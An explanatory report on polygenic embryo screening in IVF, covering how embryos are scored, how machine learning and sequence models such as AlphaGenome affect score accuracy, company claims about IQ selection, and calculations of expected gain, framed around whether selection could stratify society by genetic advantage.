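# Polygenic prediction, machine learning and embryo selection: could they divide society by genetic advantage?

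## How embryos are scored, and what the worry about stratification claims

Polygenic embryo screening (PGT-P) lets a couple use genetic predictions to choose which of their embryos from in vitro fertilisation (IVF) to transfer to the womb. A laboratory reads each embryo's DNA and computes polygenic scores, which predict traits or disease risks by summing the estimated effects of many DNA variants, most of which have little effect on their own. A handful of American companies sell the service. They began with common diseases such as diabetes, heart disease and schizophrenia, and since 2025 some have also sold scores for height and intelligence.

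One objection to embryo selection concerns its effect on society. IVF is expensive, the scores are more accurate for some ancestries than others, and children inherit genes. In *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* (2026), the bioethicist Martschenko and the sociologist Trejo warn that as the technology improves, "existing social inequalities between rich and poor Americans could turn into biological ones". This would be genetic stratification, the growth of lasting average genetic differences between social groups, in this case because some groups select embryos and others do not.

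### From egg retrieval to transfer

An IVF cycle begins with hormone injections that ripen many eggs at once. A doctor collects the eggs in a minor operation, and an embryologist fertilises the mature ones, often by injecting a single sperm into each. The embryos grow in culture for five to seven days. By then the survivors are blastocysts, hollow balls of cells with an inner cluster that becomes the fetus and an outer layer, the trophectoderm, that becomes the placenta. The numbers fall at every step. The case report *Preimplantation genetic testing and prenatal diagnosis in a family* describes a cycle in which doctors retrieved 28 eggs, 18 of them mature, and ended with nine blastocysts fit for testing. Another case report, *Preimplantation genetic testing for recurrent autosomal dominant osteogenesis imperfecta*, records eight eggs, six of them mature, and three blastocysts. Testing could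 then rule out some of the remaining embryos.

The embryologist next removes a few cells from the trophectoderm (five to ten, according to Capalbo, de Wert and colleagues' 2024 paper *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*) and freezes the embryo while the laboratory analyses them. So few cells contain too little DNA to read directly, so technicians copy it many times (whole-genome amplification). They then either sequence it or run it on a genotyping array, a chip that checks several hundred thousand chosen positions in the genome. The copying is uneven and sometimes misses one of the two versions an embryo carries at a position. Software can correct for most of this using the parents' DNA, taken from blood or saliva. Every stretch of an embryo's genome is a copy of a stretch in one of the parents, so once the software has identified which parental stretch the embryo received, it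 can fill in the positions the laboratory failed to read. Capalbo and colleagues conclude that reading errors now have at most a minor effect on the scores.

The couple then receives a report. They may pick the embryo with the lowest risk for a disease that runs in the family, use a composite health index, or only exclude embryos with very high risk scores. The clinic then thaws and transfers the chosen embryo. Klausner, Revital and colleagues (2026), who present a free calculator of screening outcomes in *PEStimate*, point out that many embryos with normal chromosomes still fail to implant or end in miscarriage. Earlier estimates of the benefit were too high because they assumed that every transfer led to a birth.

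*Utility and First Clinical Application of Screening Embryos for Polygenic Disease Risk* (Treff, Eccles and colleagues, 2019) describes the first published clinical case, which followed these steps. The researchers, all founders or employees of the company Genomic Prediction, tested six embryos for two men who had used a donor's eggs. One sample failed to amplify. The other five had normal chromosomes, and two scored at or above the 99th percentile for breast cancer risk, with more than twice the average risk. The couple decided to do another cycle before transferring any embryo.

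### Polygenic screening beside the older embryo tests

Clinics were testing embryos long before anyone gave them polygenic scores. By default, clinics rank embryos by their appearance under the microscope, but by 2020, 40% of American IVF cycles included genetic testing, according to *Preimplantation Genetic Testing for Polygenic Disease Relative Risk Reduction*, a paper from Genomic Prediction. The most common test, PGT-A (for aneuploidy), checks for missing or extra chromosomes, which often cause miscarriage. PGT-M (for monogenic disease) looks for a single damaging variant that one or both parents are known to carry, such as one that causes cystic fibrosis. A less common test, PGT-SR, detects rearranged chromosomes.

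PGT-M gives something close to a yes-or-no answer. It tests for a rare variant, usually in a gene whose function biologists understand, and an embryo that inherits the variant in the harmful form has a moderate to near-certain chance of disease. Polygenic screening relies on common variants, few of them in the protein-coding parts of genes. Most of these variants probably do nothing themselves but lie near an unidentified stretch of DNA that has an effect. The scores rank embryos by probability, so an embryo with a bad score will often grow into a healthy adult, and one with a good score may still fall ill.

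In the laboratory, though, chromosome testing and polygenic scoring overlap a great deal. Treff and colleagues did both on one platform, using one biopsy, and could add the polygenic scores at no extra cost to the patient. Clinics that already biopsy embryos can therefore adopt polygenic screening without any new procedure.

Embryo selection uses these tests to rank the embryos a couple already has, without altering them, so the same couple could have had the resulting child by chance. Apart from new mutations, that child carries only variants found in at least one parent. Embryo editing, which would change the DNA, is a separate technology, though public discussion often confuses the two. NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026) describes a "Gattaca Stack" that would combine polygenic screening with editing, artificial wombs and lab-grown eggs and sperm.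 Some futurists have taken the name from a 1997 film about a society of genetic castes.

### Building a score by hand

The effects that go into a score come from a genome-wide association study (GWAS). Researchers take a large sample of people, often from a biobank, which is a store of genetic, health and survey data on volunteers. The best known is the UK Biobank, with half a million participants. People commonly differ by a single letter at millions of places in the genome. Each person inherits one copy of the genome from each parent, so at any of these places they have 0, 1 or 2 copies of a given version, or allele. For each place separately, the researchers test whether people with more copies of one allele tend to be taller, for example, or to have a disease more often, and they estimate the effect per copy. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) puts a typical effect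 for height at 0.1 to 1 millimetre.

The score is then a weighted sum:

score = (effect 1 × copies of variant 1) + (effect 2 × copies of variant 2) + …

The table does the sum for two embryos of one couple, with four invented height variants.

| Variant | Effect per copy | Copies in embryo 1 | Contribution | Copies in embryo 2 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.8 mm | 2 | +1.6 | 1 | +0.8 |
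| B | +0.5 mm | 1 | +0.5 | 2 | +1.0 |
| C | −0.3 mm | 0 | 0 | 2 | −0.6 |
| D | +0.2 mm | 1 | +0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | | | +2.3 mm | | +1.2 mm |

Parents who wanted a taller child would transfer embryo 1, even though embryo 2 did better at variant B. Real scores differ from this example mainly in the number of variants they use. A breast cancer score that Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) applied to Chinese families in *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* has 263 variants. The height score in *From Genotype to Phenotype*, by Raben, Lello and colleagues (2021), has about 20,000. Raben and colleagues, two of whom have ties to Genomic Prediction, obtained their weights by machine learning, which estimates the effects of all the variants together, whereas a GWAS estimates them one at a time. The final step is the same sum with either method. For a disease, the weights are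 in units of risk, and the laboratory usually converts the total into a population percentile.

### Measuring accuracy and risk

For a trait such as height, the usual measure of a score's accuracy is explained variance, or R², which is the share of the differences between people that the score accounts for. It is the square of the correlation between score and trait. Raben and colleagues reported correlations of 0.64 for height and 0.27 for educational attainment, so R² is about 41% and 7%, respectively. Among people with identical education scores, the standard deviation of schooling would still be about 96% of that in the whole population (the square root of 0.93). Geneticists also use R² for diseases, by assuming that all genetic and other causes add up to a liability on a continuous scale and that people above some threshold are ill.

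The other common measure for diseases is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen person with the disease has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. A coin toss would give 0.5 and perfect separation 1. Wang and colleagues found an AUC of 0.60 among sisters, meaning that a woman who had breast cancer had a higher score than one who had not about 60 times in 100. Treff and colleagues list published values from roughly 0.6 for heart attack to about 0.9 for type 1 diabetes. Their 0.81 for coronary artery disease needs cautious interpretation because it includes age and sex as predictors, and age helps predict which adults have heart disease but not which of five embryos will develop it.

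Raben and colleagues show that risk climbs steeply in the top few percent of scores, even where the AUC is only about 0.6. But Capalbo and colleagues note that if a disease affects 10% of people and a high score triples the risk, 70% of high scorers never get it.

Embryo selection offers parents a change in risk, which can be stated in absolute or relative terms. Let K be the risk of an embryo chosen at random and P the risk of the embryo chosen by score. The absolute risk reduction is K − P, in percentage points, and the relative risk reduction is (K − P)/K. For schizophrenia, which affects about 1% of people, Capalbo and colleagues work through an optimistic case in which selection halves the risk to 0.5%. The relative reduction is 50%, but the absolute reduction is half a percentage point, so 200 couples would have to screen to prevent one case. For type 2 diabetes, Genomic Prediction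 has claimed that selecting among five embryos reduces the risk from 30% to 20%, according to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a 2025 Astral Codex Ten blog post whose author declares conflicts of interest. The relative reduction is smaller, at 33%, but the absolute reduction is 10 points, so if the claim holds, ten couples would have to screen to prevent one case. The absolute figure matters more for stratification, because a health gap between social groups consists of actual cases.

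### From the first service to scores for intelligence

Genomic Prediction began offering polygenic scores to IVF patients in 2019. A girl named Aurea appears to be the first child born after such scoring. Bloomberg's *Picking Embryos With Best Health Odds Sparks New DNA Debate* reports that her parents chose among four embryos and took the one with the best genetic odds of avoiding heart disease, diabetes and cancer. *The First Polygenic Risk Score Baby*, from the Center for Genetics and Society, a non-profit critical of the practice, adds that the four remained from sixteen embryos, six of which the laboratory had analysed. An article that the Center republished dates the birth to May 2020.

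One company originally offered embryo scores for height and intelligence, according to Capalbo and colleagues, but by 2024 the firms on the open market screened only for medical conditions. Another company, Heliospect, was meanwhile selling IQ screening in what it called "stealth mode", according to MDLinx's *Increase a baby's IQ 6+ points by… testing the embryo?* Scores for traits other than disease went on open sale in 2025. On 4 June, Nucleus Genomics (2025) launched Nucleus Embryo, whose list of traits, as given in Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby*, ran from heart disease and cancer to intelligence, baldness and left-handedness. Herasight followed within weeks with an intelligence score, which it estimated would yield a gain of about six IQ points for a couple with five embryos.

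In December 2025 a report from the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that polygenic screening was not ready for clinical use (ASRM, 2025). Companies continued to sell it, and by May 2026 they told NPR that they had scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents, and that dozens of children, possibly hundreds, had been born as a result. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*, from December 2026, reports that Nucleus was still predicting intelligence, alongside testing for about 2,000 hereditary diseases.

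### Four claims that the argument needs

The prediction that inequality will become biological depends on four narrower claims, each of which researchers can test separately.

1. *The scores predict differences between siblings.* Embryos of one couple share their parents, their ancestry and the home they would grow up in. Part of a score's accuracy among strangers can come from just those things: a variant may seem to raise school results only because it is more common in well-off families. That part is useless for ranking embryos. Selection needs direct genetic effects, meaning the effects of a person's own variants, and so the measure that counts is within-family prediction, or how well a score tells brothers and sisters apart.

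2. *Choosing among a few embryos changes outcomes enough to matter.* The variance of a score among one couple's embryos is about half that in the population, as Klausner and colleagues set out, and many couples have only a few embryos. The quantity to estimate is the expected gain, the average difference in a trait between the embryo chosen by score and one chosen at random from the same batch.

3. *Access is unequal by money, place and ancestry.* Capalbo and colleagues expect the benefits to go mainly to wealthy people of European ancestry, because of the cost of IVF and because the scores have poor portability: they lose accuracy in people whose ancestry differs from that of the people in the original studies. Astral Codex Ten replies that new technologies usually reach poorer people soon after the rich, as genome sequencing has done, but concedes that IVF itself has hardly become cheaper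 in 25 years.

4. *The advantage persists or accumulates across generations.* A child's expected score is the average of the parents' scores. If a selected person has children with an unselected partner, half of the advantage survives in the children and a quarter in the grandchildren. For it to last, families would have to select again in each generation or marry others who had done so. Martschenko and Trejo think that selected people might indeed look for selected partners.

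The quantities in the first three claims multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that selection raised some trait by three points per child, and that rich parents used it for one child in ten while nobody else used it. The gap between the two groups' averages would widen by 0.3 points in that generation. If the true gain among siblings were a third as large, the gap would widen by 0.1 points. Capalbo and colleagues cite the argument that public funding might instead narrow health gaps, because the people most susceptible to disease have the most to gain.

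Martschenko and Trejo also describe a division that could arise even if the scores were inaccurate. If people came to believe that selected children were inherently better, parents and teachers might expect more of them, and unselected children might face lower expectations and stigma. Society would then be divided by a genetic label, whether or not the groups' average genetic endowments had diverged. Sibling studies and mathematical models cannot rule this out, because it depends on what people believe about the scores and on who can buy them.

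## Method comparisons: what machine learning adds to polygenic scores

How far embryo selection could widen gaps between groups depends partly on how accurate polygenic scores become. Researchers can make the scores more accurate by collecting data on more people, or by using machine learning and other statistical methods to get more out of the data they already have. To compare methods, they train each one on the same data and test the resulting scores on other people. Nearly all of these comparisons use unrelated people, so they don't show how well a score ranks siblings.

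### Why raw GWAS effects make a poor score

A real GWAS estimates the effects of variants with some error and does not separate them cleanly from one another. The invented example in the previous section left out both problems when it added up four variants.

Parents pass on DNA in long stretches, so people who carry a given variant usually carry the same neighbouring variants too. Geneticists call this correlation linkage disequilibrium (LD). Because a GWAS tests one variant at a time, a variant that does nothing will appear to have an effect if it lies near one that does. Suppose that variant A adds 1 mm to height, that its equally common neighbour B adds nothing, and that the correlation between them is 0.8. The GWAS will show about 1 mm for A and 0.8 mm for B, and a score that includes both will count nearly the same millimetre twice. With all variants put on a common scale,

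GWAS effect of A = true effect of A + sum over neighbours (correlation with A × true effect of neighbour) + error

The error term causes the other problem, because a score adds up many small errors. In a GWAS of N people, the error in each estimated effect has a variance of about 1/N. For example, a hypothetical trait might have a heritability of 40%, meaning that genetic differences account for 40% of its variance, and a score made of 100,000 independent variants from a GWAS of 100,000 people. The errors would add 100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 unit of variance to the score, while the true effects would add only 0.4. The score's R² would be 0.4² / (0.4 + 1), or about 11%. With a million people in the GWAS, it would be 32%.

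### Dropping, penalising and shrinking effects

The oldest remedy, clumping and thresholding, keeps the variant with the strongest evidence in each region of the genome and drops those correlated with it. It then discards every variant that misses a chosen significance threshold. This stops the double counting and removes much of the noise, but it also loses thousands of real effects that are too small to pass the threshold.

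LASSO regression chooses all the weights together. In the version that Raben and colleagues used for height, the computer looks for the weights that minimise

½ × sum of (actual trait − predicted trait)² + λ × sum of the absolute weights

The first term falls as the predictions improve. The second is a penalty equal to λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, so a variant gets a nonzero weight only if it improves the fit by more than the penalty it adds. Once one of two highly correlated variants is in the score, the other adds little and usually gets a weight of zero. The researchers try many values of λ and keep the one that predicts best in people left out of the training. This form of LASSO needs each participant's genome and trait data, which biobanks release only to approved projects.

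LDpred2 and PRS-CS need only published GWAS results and a table of LD correlations from a reference sample. Both are Bayesian methods that start from an assumption about how effect sizes are spread across the genome (the prior) and use it to shrink the GWAS estimates towards zero. The benefit comes from shrinking unevenly, so that weak estimates, which are mostly noise, almost vanish while strong ones keep most of their size. Shrinking every estimate by the same fraction would leave the embryos in the same order. To produce this uneven shrinkage, LDpred2 assumes that only some variants have any effect, while PRS-CS uses a single distribution with a sharp peak near zero and long tails. The software then draws many sets of effects that fit both the GWAS results and the LD table, and averages them.

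Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced a newer method, SBayesRC, in *Leveraging functional genomic annotations and genome coverage to improve polygenic prediction*. It also uses biological knowledge, weighting about seven million common variants with the help of 96 annotations. An annotation is a fact about a variant's position, such as that a change there would alter a protein, or that the surrounding DNA has hardly changed during mammalian evolution. SBayesRC assigns each variant probabilities of belonging to five groups, one with no effect and four in which a variant typically explains between 0.001% and 1% of the genetic variance. The annotations shift those probabilities, and the program estimates the size of each shift from the GWAS results. When two neighbouring variants have almost the same GWAS effect, the one in an important position gets more weight. Stretches of DNA shared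 by 29 mammal species make up 2.9% of the genome but contributed about 40% of the scores' accuracy.

### Tests on the same data

Zheng and colleagues compared the methods on 28 traits in UK Biobank participants of European ancestry. They trained on nine-tenths of the sample, tested on the rest, and repeated this ten times. They compared the results with those of SBayesR, an earlier Bayesian method that uses no annotations, applied to a standard set of about one million variants. The last column of the table converts the average differences into R² for a trait where SBayesR explains 10% of the variance.

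| Method | Variants | Annotations | R² relative to SBayesR | Example R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDpred2 | 1 million | no | −3.2% | 9.7% |
| SBayesRC | 7 million | no | +2.8% | 10.3% |
| SBayesRC | 1 million | yes | +3.2% | 10.3% |
| SBayesRC | 7 million | yes | +14.2% | 11.4% |

Adding more variants or annotations alone helped little, but adding both helped much more. The authors attribute this to the smaller set of variants often lacking the one that causes the effect, which leaves the model to rely on a nearby variant whose annotation can be misleading. MegaPRS, a rival method, came within about 4% of SBayesRC with the same seven million variants and annotations, so most of the improvement came from the extra data.

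The expected gain from embryo selection rises with the square root of R², so a 14% increase in R² raises the expected gain by only about 7%.

Zheng and colleagues also trained scores on a GWAS of 700,000 people and tested them in LifeLines, a Dutch cohort. SBayesRC reached an R² of 0.40 for height and 0.16 for body mass index. Raben and colleagues had reached about 0.41 for height using LASSO and a smaller training sample, but they tested their score on other participants in the British biobank they had trained it on. A score usually predicts better in the biobank it was trained on than in another country, so comparing the two figures doesn't show which method is better.

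Developers choose which traits and competing methods to use when testing their own, which may make the newest method look better than it is. For *A literature-derived benchmarking database for single-ancestry polygenic risk score construction methods*, Sebastian, Yu and Jin (2026) collected 7,360 pairwise comparisons of 14 methods from 26 papers to check for this. Newer methods tended to rank higher in papers that introduced a method, but publication date mattered much less in later papers that applied or compared existing methods. LDpred2 and AnnoPred, an early method that uses annotations, ranked highest in both groups of papers. Clumping and thresholding ranked at or near the bottom, as did LDpred2-inf, a simple version of LDpred2 that assumes every variant has some effect.

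The ranking is based on how often each method won, not by how much, and the order changes from trait to trait. Clumping and thresholding ranked second for Alzheimer's disease, perhaps because one gene, *APOE*, has an unusually large effect on it. LDpred2 ranked 13th for platelet count. SBayesRC is not among the 14 methods, so the ranking doesn't test the 14% advantage its developers reported.

### Neural networks against linear scores

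All the scores so far are linear, meaning that each copy of a variant adds the same amount whatever else is in the genome. A neural network can also represent interactions, in which one variant matters only when another is present. If such interactions caused much of the variation between people, deep learning could greatly improve the scores.

In *Performance of deep-learning-based approaches to improve polygenic scores*, Kelemen, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this on up to 28 traits in 125,000 UK Biobank participants of European ancestry. For each trait they trained two networks of the same shape, only one of which could represent interactions, and compared both with a published linear score. The network with interactions had a median R² about 7% higher than the one without, but it reached only 93% of the linear score's R². When they added environmental variables to both the network and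 the linear score, the network reached 95% of the linear score's R².

Kelemen and colleagues even gave the networks an advantage by multiplying each variant by its weight in the published score before feeding it in, so a network could have matched that score simply by adding up its inputs. They did this because LD could look like an interaction between variants in earlier studies. Two measured variants may jointly mark an unmeasured one better than either does alone, and a network can use that pattern to predict better even when the variants don't interact. In simulated traits with no interactions, networks that could represent interactions still beat those that could not by 3.7%.

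The simulations also show that there may be little to gain. When the researchers made a trait depend entirely on four-way interactions, the more flexible network was only about 10% better. Linear models capture most of the variance that interactions produce, as theory predicts. The study was limited because 21 of the 28 traits were cancers and the researchers trained the networks on only 75,000 people per trait, far fewer than contribute to the largest GWASs.

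Some deep models have beaten linear ones. In *Deep integrative models for large-scale human genomics*, which covered eight traits and 413,736 people, a neural network's AUC for type 1 diabetes was 0.04 higher than LASSO's. *Deep learning-based polygenic risk analysis for Alzheimer's disease prediction* reports an AUC of 0.84, but the 0.74 it cites for a conventional score comes from other research. In *Interpreting artificial neural networks to detect genome-wide association signals for complex traits*, a network predicted about as well as logistic regression and slightly worse than REGENIE, a standard GWAS program, though prediction was not the study's aim.

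The best recent result for deep learning comes from Zhu, Ghose and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal deep learning enhances genomic risk prediction for cardiometabolic diseases*. Their network, DeepGP, reads about 100,000 variants in order along each chromosome. It beat a conventional score on all eight diseases tested. Its AUC was 0.76 for heart attack, against 0.67 for the conventional score, and 0.64 for type 2 diabetes, against 0.60. In a separate analysis it also beat PRS-CSx, a version of PRS-CS designed for several ancestries.

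It is hard to tell how much of this would carry over to embryos. All the models included age and sex, and DeepGP lost accuracy when the researchers removed them. Some of its lead may come from fitting the effect of age better than a linear model can, which would not help with embryos. The conventional score in the main comparison was also a weak baseline, since it used clumped variants and effects estimated only from the study's own training sample. A published linear score can draw on many cohorts, because research groups share GWAS results far more freely than the individual genomes DeepGP needs. For now, this gives linear methods an advantage that a better network design would not remove.

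### AlphaGenome and other sequence models

Another kind of AI predicts what a piece of DNA does inside a cell. AlphaGenome, from Google DeepMind, takes a sequence of one million DNA letters and predicts thousands of measurements along it, such as how active the genes are, how accessible the DNA is and where the cell cuts and joins its gene transcripts. To estimate a variant's effect, a researcher runs the model on each version of the sequence and compares the outputs. According to *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, the model matched or beat the best competing models in 25 of 26 tests of variant effect prediction.

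Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026), released in September, predicts the molecular effects of every possible single-letter change in the human genome, about nine billion in total, and gives each change one overall impact score. It does not estimate how many millimetres a variant adds to height or how much it raises the risk of diabetes, so a polygenic score would still need a GWAS to supply the weights.

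The Atlas can help researchers find variants worth weighting in a polygenic score. Gareth Hawkes of the University of Exeter used it to group rare variants in over 54,000 UK Biobank participants, and found 22% more trait associations outside the protein-coding parts of genes, mainly with protein levels in the blood. For body mass index, he focused on the 1% of non-coding variants with the largest predicted impact and identified 19 regions of the genome. Neither result is a polygenic score, and no published score appears to use AlphaGenome yet.

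Researchers have built risk scores with older sequence models. In *Improving polygenic prediction from whole-genome sequencing data by leveraging predicted epigenomic features*, Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2025) reconstructed both copies of each person's DNA in chosen regions and ran them through Enformer, which they call a genomic large language model. They then trained a second, nonlinear model to predict disease from Enformer's output. They report clear improvements over existing methods for breast cancer and type 2 diabetes in the UK Biobank. Their breast cancer test used 10,547 women with the disease, the same number without it, and five regions of the genome, so it doesn't show how the method would compare with a score built from the whole genome and the largest GWAS. In *Haplotype function score improves biological interpretation and cross-ancestry polygenic prediction*, Song, Shi and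 Lin (2024) also report better prediction, using a sequence model called Sei.

Deep learning models that predict gene activity from DNA are good at explaining why one gene is more active than another. But He, Palamuttam and Danko (2025), in *Training deep learning models on personalized genomic sequences improves variant effect prediction*, note that several studies found them poor at predicting how the same gene's activity differs between people. This weakness matters for embryo selection. Training on personal genomes helps. *Fine-tuning sequence to function deep learning models on large-scale proteomic data* describes the model Borzoi, further trained on 54,219 people's DNA and protein levels. It beat a linear model when it specialised in a single gene, but no version trained on many genes was accurate for new genes in new people.

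### Machine learning on the trait data

A GWAS also requires data on who has the trait, and biobank records are patchy. A participant with undiagnosed diabetes counts as healthy, and so does someone who came close to a diagnosis. Neural networks can fill some of these gaps. For 44 traits in the UK Biobank, *Genetic association studies using disease liabilities from deep neural networks* replaced the yes-or-no diagnosis with a probability of disease that a network estimated from medical records, family history, lifestyle surveys and laboratory tests.

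Estimated heritability rose, but the GWAS identified significantly more genome regions only when the researchers combined the network's estimates with the actual diagnoses. This kind of machine learning could in effect enlarge a biobank without recruiting anyone. It could also change what the score predicts. If the network relies on smoking or income to estimate the risk of heart disease, the GWAS may pick up variants related to either, and the study's measures of success would not reveal this.

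### What the companies document

Embryo scores rely less on recent AI than descriptions of them can suggest. Raben and colleagues, the group with ties to Genomic Prediction, introduce their height score with a comparison to AlphaGo, the neural network that mastered the board game Go. But the method they document is LASSO, a kind of linear regression from the 1990s. They also write that studies comparing such methods with neural networks had found that neither consistently performed better.

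Herasight's *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* describes scores for 17 diseases. Each is a weighted sum over about 7.3 million variants with functional annotations, a design close to that of SBayesRC. Herasight calculates that the R² of its scores is on average 28% higher than that of leading academic scores, and more than twice that of scores from its competitors Orchid and Genomic Prediction. It also examined five customers' reports from Nucleus Genomics, dated up to June 2025. Nine of the disease scores appeared to be free public scores, mostly at least five years old, and the score for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder had only 12 variants. Herasight sells a rival product, and Nucleus may have changed its scores since. But anyone can check a variant count, and 12 variants cannot capture much of a trait that thousands of variants influence.

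### Larger samples against better algorithms

Herasight's figures for type 2 diabetes allow a rough comparison of the effects of method and sample size. Herasight estimates that Orchid's score explains about 5% of the liability to the disease. Herasight's own score, trained on nearly ten times as many cases, explains about 17%. SBayesRC beat LDpred2 by between 4% and 22% in Zheng and colleagues' tests on height and body mass index, depending on the trait and the size of the GWAS. Even a 22% improvement would raise Orchid's 5% only to about 6%. If Herasight's estimate of its competitor is fair, most of the gap comes from the data.

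Raben and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2021, calling progress "data limited". They found that accuracy grows roughly in proportion to N/(N + b), where N is the number of people in the training data and b depends on the trait. The invented trait from the start of this section follows this rule, with b equal to 250,000 and an upper limit of 40% on R². Increasing the training data from 100,000 to 400,000 people raises R² from 11% to 25%, but another fourfold increase, from one million to four million, raises it only from 32% to 38%. At 400,000 people, an algorithm with 14% higher R² would add about as much as recruiting another 190,000 participants.

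Henches, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Polygenic risk score prediction accuracy convergence*, looked for this flattening in real data. Published accuracies for six diseases rose only weakly with sample size, because the studies also differed in their methods and populations. So the team rebuilt the scores from 35 GWASs with a single method, LDpred2, and tested them in 392,423 Finns and a smaller group of UK Biobank participants of non-European ancestry. Accuracy rose quickly at first, but recent GWASs added much less, even though the largest heart disease GWAS had an effective sample size of over 600,000 people. They expect larger samples alone to bring only modest improvements.

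Height is furthest along this curve. According to Raben and colleagues, their score from about 400,000 people and another from a GWAS of about four million both explain roughly as much of the variation in height as earlier studies had estimated common variants could.

### The ceiling, and what rare variants could add

A linear score cannot explain more of a trait than its variants account for, however many people are studied. This limit, called the SNP heritability (a SNP, or single-nucleotide polymorphism, is a one-letter variant), is normally well below the heritability that researchers estimate by comparing identical and fraternal twins. For body mass index, Henches and colleagues cite a twin estimate of 75%, while SBayesRC's best score explained 16%. Larger samples could close part of this gap. Twin studies may also overstate heritability, for instance if families treat identical twins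 more alike than fraternal ones. The rest of the gap may come from variants that current scores leave out.

For diseases, heritability also limits the AUC. By the approximation that Henches and colleagues use, if a disease affects 10% of people, a score that explains 5% of the variation in liability has an AUC of about 0.62. The AUC rises to 0.74 if the score explains 20% and to 0.87 if it explains 50%. Even a perfect genetic score would misrank many pairs of people, because the environment and chance account for the rest of the variation.

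Adding more common variants no longer seems to help much. Zheng and colleagues found no improvement when they went from seven to ten million of them. Adding rare variants could still help, because genotyping arrays skip most of them and software infers them poorly from neighbouring variants. Henches and colleagues measured the loss on one chromosome in 125,152 people whose genomes had been fully sequenced. On average, the inferred data captured half of the variation at each sequenced position, and the array variants used as proxies captured a quarter. These averages include many very rare variants that each explain almost nothing across the population, so the averages do not mean that scores miss half of the heritability. How much scores miss depends on how quickly effects grow as variants become rarer. Henches and colleagues had to set that rate with an ad hoc fit, because existing estimates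 disagreed widely.

Computing power is becoming less of an obstacle. *Toward whole-genome inference of polygenic scores with fast and memory-efficient algorithms* (Zabad, Haryan and colleagues, 2025) describes software that can handle tens of millions of variants. Statistical power is harder to obtain, especially for rare variants. If one person in 10,000 carries a variant, a biobank of 500,000 people contains about 50 carriers, too few to measure anything but a large effect. Sequence models could help by picking out the rare variants most likely to matter, or by grouping variants with similar predicted effects so that researchers can test them together. Identifying a rare variant with a large effect could considerably benefit a couple who carry it. If one parent has a single copy, each embryo has a 50% chance of inheriting it, and that variant would distinguish the embryos more clearly than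 hundreds of variants with small effects.

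## Mathematical models: how much choosing among a few embryos can change

A more accurate score helps parents only if their embryos have different scores, and the scores of one couple's embryos vary less than those of unrelated people. The first child born after polygenic screening is about six years old, so nobody can yet observe how selection affects adult height, intelligence or health. Researchers instead use the accuracy of the score, the number of embryos and the laws of inheritance to calculate the expected gain.

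### The formula for the expected gain

When a score is expressed in the units of the trait, such as IQ points, its variance across the population is R² × SD², where SD is the standard deviation of the trait. Each embryo's score is the average of its parents' scores plus a random deviation, which depends on which half of each parent's DNA it inherited. The average of two unrelated people's scores has half the variance of one person's score, so if the total variance stays the same across generations, the random deviation must supply the other half. Embryos of one couple share the parental average and differ only in the deviation, so the standard deviation of their scores is SD × √(R²/2).

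How far the best embryo stands above the average depends on how many there are. Let E(n) be the expected maximum of n random draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. Then

expected gain = E(n) × SD × √(R²/2)

IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points. Nucleus reports an R² of 0.19 for its newest intelligence score, which it tested on siblings, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026). The scores of one couple's embryos would then have a standard deviation of 15 × √(0.19/2), or 4.62 points. On average, the highest-scoring of five embryos would be 1.16 × 4.62 = 5.4 points above the couple's average embryo, and the highest-scoring of ten would be 7.1 points above.

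Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, derived an approximate version of this formula and checked it on simulated embryos. They started from the genomes of 102 Ashkenazi Jewish couples and 919 young Greek men. For each real or randomly matched pair, they simulated how DNA is shuffled when eggs and sperm form, and produced 10 or 50 embryos. To vary the scores' accuracy, they built one score from chromosome 1 alone, another from chromosomes 1 and 2, and so on up to the whole genome. The average gain rose with the square root of R², as the formula predicts, and results were the same for real and random couples.

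The best scores available at the time explained 24% of the variation in height and 4% of the variation in IQ. With five embryos, the gain was about 2.5 centimetres or 2.5 IQ points. Nucleus's score explains more than four times as much of the variation in IQ, which doubles the gain. SBayesRC explained 40% of the variation in height in the Dutch cohort, which would give a gain of about 3.1 centimetres.

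Because the embryos were simulated, this check covers how scores pass from parents to children but not whether they predict siblings' actual heights and IQs. Karavani and colleagues also regard their estimates as upper bounds. People tend to marry others like themselves, which reduces the differences among a couple's embryos relative to those in the population, and an R² measured in unrelated people is often too high for siblings.

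### What a 14.3-point gap between embryos means

In September 2026 Nucleus published a much larger number. It calculated that the highest and lowest intelligence scores among ten embryos of one couple would differ by 14.3 IQ points on average, and among five embryos by 10.8. The formula gives almost the same figures. Because the normal distribution is symmetrical, the lowest-scoring embryo is on average as far below the middle as the highest-scoring one is above it, so the gap is 2 × 7.1 = 14.2 points with ten embryos and 2 × 5.4 = 10.8 with five. Radar Digital reports that Nucleus's document puts the advantage of the best of ten over an average embryo at about 7.2 points.

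The smaller number is the benefit to parents. Without scores, a clinic would choose by the embryos' appearance or at random, so the couple would on average get an average embryo. Only a couple who would otherwise have transferred the lowest-scoring of their ten embryos could expect to gain 14.3 points. The statistical geneticist Sasha Gusev had already objected to this kind of comparison in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* because it doesn't match any choice parents actually face.

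Komando (2026), in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ…*, cites an outside analysis that put the advantage over an average embryo closer to five points. Choosing among about five embryos at Nucleus's stated accuracy would give roughly that advantage, as would choosing among ten with an R² of only 9%. Herasight's calculator showed 5.9 points for five embryos in 2025, and later 5.3, according to Astral Codex Ten. Under the formula, these figures imply an R² of about 23% and 18%, respectively.

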